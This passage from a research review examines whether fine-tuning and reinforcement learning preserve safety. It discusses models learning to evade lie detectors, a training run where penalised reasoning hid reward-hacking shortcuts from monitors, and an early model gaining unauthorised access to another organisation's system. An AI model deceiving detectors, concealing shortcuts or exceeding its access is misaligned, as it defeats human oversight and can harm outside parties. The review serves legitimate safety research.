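DPO learns from a fixed pair of answers and doesn't explore. At realistic true positive rates, models trained with it lied in fewer than 25% of answers, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. In examples on 100 prompts, a GRPO model trained with a 95% detector lied 8% of the time, and one trained with a 57% detector lied 93% of the time. A DPO model trained with an 82% detector lied 15% of the time.

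With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty brought the rate of lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, leaving the reward model few examples of successful lies to learn from, the penalty's strength made much less difference.

The detector read the original model's activations, so changes in the trained models' activations can't explain the evasion. The trained models learned wordings that the detector misclassified. Many of their lies still scored higher than truthful answers did, so a lower threshold would have caught more lies but also flagged more truthful answers.

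This experiment comes closer than the probe study to testing whether training preserves honesty, because Llama had already been trained to be honest and the rewards gave it an incentive to stop. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, little exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. However, they report honesty only at the end of training.

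### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion, and found less undetected deception in larger models. With a true positive rate of 99%, it fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama to 14% in the largest. Larger models could have made the problem worse, because a better reward model learns more from each lie the detector misses.

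The detector's 99% detection rate was measured on lies in the dataset, while the 14% undetected rate was measured on the trained model's answers, after reinforcement learning, which can train the model to exploit gaps in the detector. The evaluation also counts a lie as detected only if the detector scores it above 0.999, whatever threshold the labelling used. Even with perfect detection, some labels would still have favoured lies, because the simulated labellers preferred a flagged lie 12% of the time.

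When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at learning the preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Larger reference models lied less, and training held the KL divergence from them near 0.15. Some of the trend may therefore come from a more honest starting point that the model could not move far from. A run that allowed a larger divergence might not show the same trend.

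The figure for the 405-billion-parameter model comes from a single run. Without that run, the downward trend still held when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, but it was less certain for weaker detectors. The study did not include models that reason at length before answering, whose lies may be harder to detect.

A cheaper version of the procedure rejects every flagged answer without having a careful labeller check it. It did about as well. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had an undetected deception rate of 10% to 20%.

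The procedure was more sensitive to the data used to fit the detector. On familiar data, a detector that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers in models with more than 1 billion weights. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted the detector on MASK and applied it to the other dataset, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. Careful labellers would then have to check more than 3,000 of every 10,000 truthful answers, instead of fewer than 300. Undetected deception stayed close to its earlier level, especially in larger models, so the main harm was the added cost of labelling.

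Changing which model wrote the answers could disrupt detectors just as much. At high true positive rates, detectors fitted on other models' answers wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote itself. Fine-tuning changes a model's style, so a detector fitted before training may be similarly mismatched by the end.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

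Some researchers think developers should keep probes out of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and Zvi Mowshowitz in 2025 called the practice "the most forbidden technique". On this view, a probe is valuable as a test that training has never influenced. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the danger to natural selection. If training repeatedly produces bad behaviours and a detector removes only those it detects, the undetected ones remain.

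The dispute grew sharper in early 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire set out a plan in *Intentional design* to use such tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the idea, presents it as a way to steer training precisely. Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, objects that training pressure on any interpretability tool eventually degrades it.

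In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) replies that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that it is an empirical question whether internal signals are a worse stand-in than outputs. Some goals, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched, may be easier to specify internally. He also doubts that lie detectors are yet reliable enough to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

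Wehner and Fritz used DPO to reduce a model's toxicity. New probes had an AUROC of 0.77 on the model trained with a text classifier's preferences and 0.93 on the model trained with a probe's. This complicates the critics' case because keeping probes out of training may not keep them accurate, though this was one run on a small model.

Nanda worries most about probes that developers refit regularly, because these could teach a model to represent a property in ways no probe can read. In the Zurich and Tübingen study, new probes worked almost as well as before. But when the researchers fitted a probe from scratch at every step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers. The runs also lasted 50 updates or fewer, so a run of thousands could turn out differently.

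He also expects evasion to depend on what else the training rewards. If a model can do its task well without lying, gradient descent puts little pressure on it to evade an honesty probe. Ordinary fine-tuning on maths or programming would then be much safer than Cundy and Gleave's setting, where successful lies earned the highest reward.

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with the critics about language models but defends a different design, in which the reward may depend on a probe but can't directly change the part of the system that the probe reads. He concedes that such a system could still stumble on an undetected form of deception and then learn to repeat it. In much the same way, GRPO training found lies that a frozen detector missed.

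Critics and defenders both propose safeguards, but some are better suited than others to checking that a safety property is preserved. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes running all evaluations on the model as it was before training on internal signals. This keeps the training from distorting the evaluations, but it can't show whether a property survived the training. Cundy and Gleave's separate monitor can, if it doesn't share the blind spots of the detector used in training.

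## Evidence on larger models and longer runs, and what the checks cost

Most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and many ran for 2,000 updates or fewer. The lie-detector study included a model with 405 billion weights, but did only one run at that size. Developers of the leading models train larger networks for longer, often with reinforcement learning. They need to know whether the same damage occurs in those runs and whether checking for it is practical.

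### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In some reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if the solution to a maths problem is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that this kind of training leaves safety intact.

Their theory treats an answer as following one of several paths, or general ways of responding. Path r has a success rate g(r) and a safety rate s(r). Training maximises success minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, and the best policy gives each path the probability

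p_new(r) = p_old(r) e^(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore favours paths that succeed, and safety changes only if success and safety are related. Suppose the original model succeeds half the time. If 90% of its successful answers and 90% of its failures are safe, favouring success leaves the safety rate at 90%. If 80% of the successes and all the failures are safe, the rate also starts at 90% but falls towards 80%.

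Cho and colleagues prove that when success and safety are related, the safety rate changes by at most √χ², where χ² measures how much the path probabilities have changed. This bound is loose. If the model starts with a success rate p and training removes all its failures, χ² is 1/p − 1. With p = 0.8, the bound allows a change of 50 percentage points, although training has moved only 20% of the probability. With p = 0.5 or less, the bound is at least 100 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any change.

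The KL penalty adds little protection at the strengths used, 0.0001 for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.001 for the 32-billion-weight one. Even at 0.001, the best policy multiplies a path's probability relative to another path's by about 22,000 if the first path's success rate is one percentage point higher.

A larger gap is that the theory treats each prompt separately. Maths training contains no harmful requests, so in the theory it doesn't change the answers to them. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, which is how ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. The theorem also describes only the best policy, so it gives no guarantee for the updates that lead to it.

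The experiments are therefore the stronger evidence. Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. They also tested OpenThinker and s1.1, which other groups had made by supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers). The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts.

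| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, programming | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3 | 17.1 |
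| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.9 | 50.3 |

Across all five collections, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. But all of the reduction came from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that gave harmful answers to most of the prompts. In the other four runs, the rate rose by an average of about 2.4 points. The rise for the 32-billion-weight model in the table is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

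Reinforcement learning did far less damage here than supervised fine-tuning, though it did not keep the property fixed in every model. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised models learned from different data. Reinforcement learning may do less damage partly because the model trains on its own answers, so its behaviour has to change less.

The result depends on which behaviour training rewards. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, reinforcement learning made models dishonest when undetected lies earned a higher reward than the truth. A program that checks a maths answer gives no such bonus for lying. Cho and colleagues measured safety only before and after training, so their study doesn't show how safe the models were in between.

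### Better settings without a safety constraint

Some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning may come from poor settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on the public instruction datasets Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA. They reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of updates, and the models remained equally useful. They used no safety data and did not constrain the updates.

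Kwak and colleagues also propose an exponential moving average of the weights. In its usual form, the trainer keeps a second copy of the model and moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights after each update. Averaging cancels much of the noise from individual batches but only delays a steady drift. If the fraction is 1% and the weights move the same distance in the same direction at every update, the averaged copy ends up 99 updates behind. Kwak and colleagues report that their version preserved safety better than existing methods that need extra safety data.

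These results may help explain why ordinary data, even from the same Alpaca collection, did much more harm in some experiments than in others. They also mean that a defence should be tested against well-tuned fine-tuning. A method that beats badly tuned fine-tuning may have no advantage over lowering the learning rate, which requires nothing extra.

The evidence is limited because Kwak and colleagues identified unsafe answers by matching keywords, which can miss an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful information. Their datasets were also harmless. Gentler settings would also slow learning from harmful examples, but the training would still push the model towards harmful answers.

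Careful settings and tests may be enough for a developer who has harmless data and controls the training. A constraint on every update is easier to justify when customers supply the data, when the reward may favour unsafe behaviour, or when the model acts while it learns.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A constraint can also make matters worse if it limits the wrong quantity. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. In reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn reward through a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests instead of solving the problem. Google penalized such shortcuts, and in this run the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

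Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) adds that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

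Google analysed a small run that was separate from any production model. Mentions of shortcuts fell in that run but stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

If a developer had set a limit on how often the reasoning mentioned shortcuts, every update could have passed the check, and the measurement would have improved while the behaviour got worse. The frozen probes in the harmfulness experiments failed in the same way. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who follows this policy can still look for shortcuts in the reasoning and test the solutions separately.

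### How laboratories test models during development

In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude models mainly compare a model about to be released with earlier ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5.

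Anthropic released these models after weighing many measures together. A rule that no safety measure may ever decline would have blocked Opus 5.5, but a rule allowing some decline might not have.

Testing can also start before a model is finished. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations in September, more than six weeks before publishing them. But METR was measuring the model's ability to do AI research, and a single snapshot can't show how a property changed during training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several other safeguards, including monitoring models during training, isolating their working environments, and reviewing a new model before staff start using it.

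No public document found so far shows a leading laboratory enforcing a hard safety limit at every update of a production run. Laboratories don't publish everything about their training, so some may enforce such a limit without disclosing it.

An incident at Anthropic shows why safety matters in unfinished models. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the incident in August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. Because this kind of monitoring happens after the fact, it can't prevent such behaviour.

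### The cost of a second gradient

Some methods of protecting each update slow training more than others. A projection computed once adds almost no time to each step, but recomputing the safety gradient at every step, as Entesari and Fazlyab do, roughly doubles the time per step.

The computation doubles because each update uses ten safety examples alongside ten task examples. A run with 1,000 task examples per update could add ten safety examples for about 1% more computation, if the examples are similar in length. The estimate of the safety gradient would be just as noisy, though, because the noise depends only on the number of safety examples.

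Memory can be a bigger problem for large models. The filter needs separate task and safety gradients to calculate how far they conflict. With LoRA, each gradient covers only the small adapter, but when all the weights are trained, the second gradient for a trillion-weight model takes 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

Entesari and Fazlyab's version with an adaptive penalty in place of the barrier is faster, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

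∇(L_task + λg) = ∇L_task + λ∇g

Here g is the safety constraint and λ is the penalty weight. The update needs only this sum, so one backward pass can compute it. The safety examples still have to go through the model, but the running time falls to about that of an ordinary penalty method.

Task accuracy with this shortcut was within two points of the filter's on all three tasks, but the model was less safe after training on either news sorting or maths. Unlike the filter, the shortcut does not check each update before applying it.

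### The cost of measuring at every update

The filter and its shortcut control a safety loss on example answers. To find out what the model itself would write, a developer has to generate new responses and judge them. Doing this at every update takes far more compute than calculating a second gradient.

Suppose a run has 10,000 updates. The developer wants at most a 1% chance that any of the 10,000 tests will understate the true rate of harmful answers by more than one percentage point. Dividing the 1% equally allows each test a failure probability of one in a million. By Hoeffding's inequality, N responses are enough if

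e^(−2N × 0.01²) ≤ 0.000001

which gives N ≥ ln(1,000,000) / 0.0002, or about 69,000. The whole run therefore needs about 690 million responses. At 200 tokens each, that is 138 billion tokens. If the run itself trains on batches of ten, it processes only 100,000 examples, so the tests would involve 6,900 times as many responses as the training does examples.

For comparison, Anthropic searched about 481 million existing transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents. A quick first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A laboratory could screen test responses similarly, but it would first have to generate them, and the 690 million responses cover only one property in one run. A quick scan can also miss cases.

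A developer can reuse the same 69,000 prompts at every update, provided that the current model generates the responses and neither the prompts nor the test results influence the training. If the developer changes the training in response to a test, later models depend partly on those prompts, and the simple calculation no longer holds unless each test uses new prompts.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case, a harmful rate near 50%, so a developer with a very safe model can use fewer responses. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of getting no harmful answers in 1,375 responses would be less than one in a million. A perfect score on 1,375 prompts can therefore show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%. This test needs one-fiftieth as many responses, but it often rejects good models, and would fail one with a true rate of 0.1% about three times in four.

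All these figures assume the judge makes no mistakes. If it misses one harmful answer in ten, sampling more responses will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that error.

### Cheaper schedules

Testing less often is the most effective way to reduce the work of checking. The table applies the same formula to a run of 10,000 updates, again with a total failure probability of 1%.

| Schedule | Error allowed | Responses per test | Total responses |
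|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 1 point | 69,000 | 690 million |
| Every update | 5 points | 2,800 | 28 million |
| Every 100 updates | 1 point | 46,000 | 4.6 million |
| Every 1,000 updates | 1 point | 35,000 | 350,000 |
| End of the run | 1 point | 23,000 | 23,000 |

Testing every 100 updates needs about 150 times fewer responses than testing every update, for the same precision. But the model can become unsafe between tests. One Llama model became unsafe within four updates on harmful data.

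Between full tests, the developer could partly check the model by saving the responses from the last full test and having the current model calculate how likely it would be to write them. This is faster than generating new responses, and the average change in log-probability estimates the KL divergence between the earlier and current models' answers. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of harmful answers on those prompts can't have changed by more than √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.0002 per answer would limit the change to one percentage point, while 0.02 would allow ten. Ordinary training might quickly exceed 0.0002, so the measurement may be more useful for deciding when to run the next full test than for guaranteeing that the rate has barely changed.

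Measuring the probability that a reply opens with a refusal takes even less compute, because the model needs to predict only the first token. But Tian and colleagues' results show that a high probability is weak evidence of safety in a model trained on harmful data.

Rollback makes periodic tests more useful. The developer saves the model whenever it passes a test, and returns to the last passing checkpoint if a later test fails. The checkpoint must include the optimiser's running averages, since momentum from the failed stretch could otherwise push the model the same way again. The developer also has to change something before continuing, such as the learning rate or the data. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, which could help a developer decide what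 to change.

With rollback, a developer can end up with a safe model even if training was unsafe for a while, but has to repeat up to a full interval of work after each failure. Rollback can't undo anything the model did in the meantime, so it suits a chatbot trained on fixed examples better than an agent with access to real systems. Repeated attempts also give an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing when it should fail, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will pass is 64%.

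A safety margin can allow for both sampling error and drift between tests. Suppose the real limit is 5%, the test may be wrong by one percentage point, and the rate might rise by two points before the next test. The developer should then continue only if the measured rate is 2% or less. This margin gives up some task performance, because it rejects models that are within the real limit.

Knowing how much drift to allow for between tests is difficult. In the RefusalGuard experiment, the attack success rate rose by as much as ten points between checkpoints in ordinary fine-tuning, but by at most one point with the penalty on refusal directions. An imperfect constraint on each update can therefore make periodic testing more practical, because slower drift allows a smaller margin or longer intervals between tests. These figures come from a single run of each kind, so a developer would need to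 measure the drift on their own model and data. Even then, an unusual batch could cause more drift than the margin allows.
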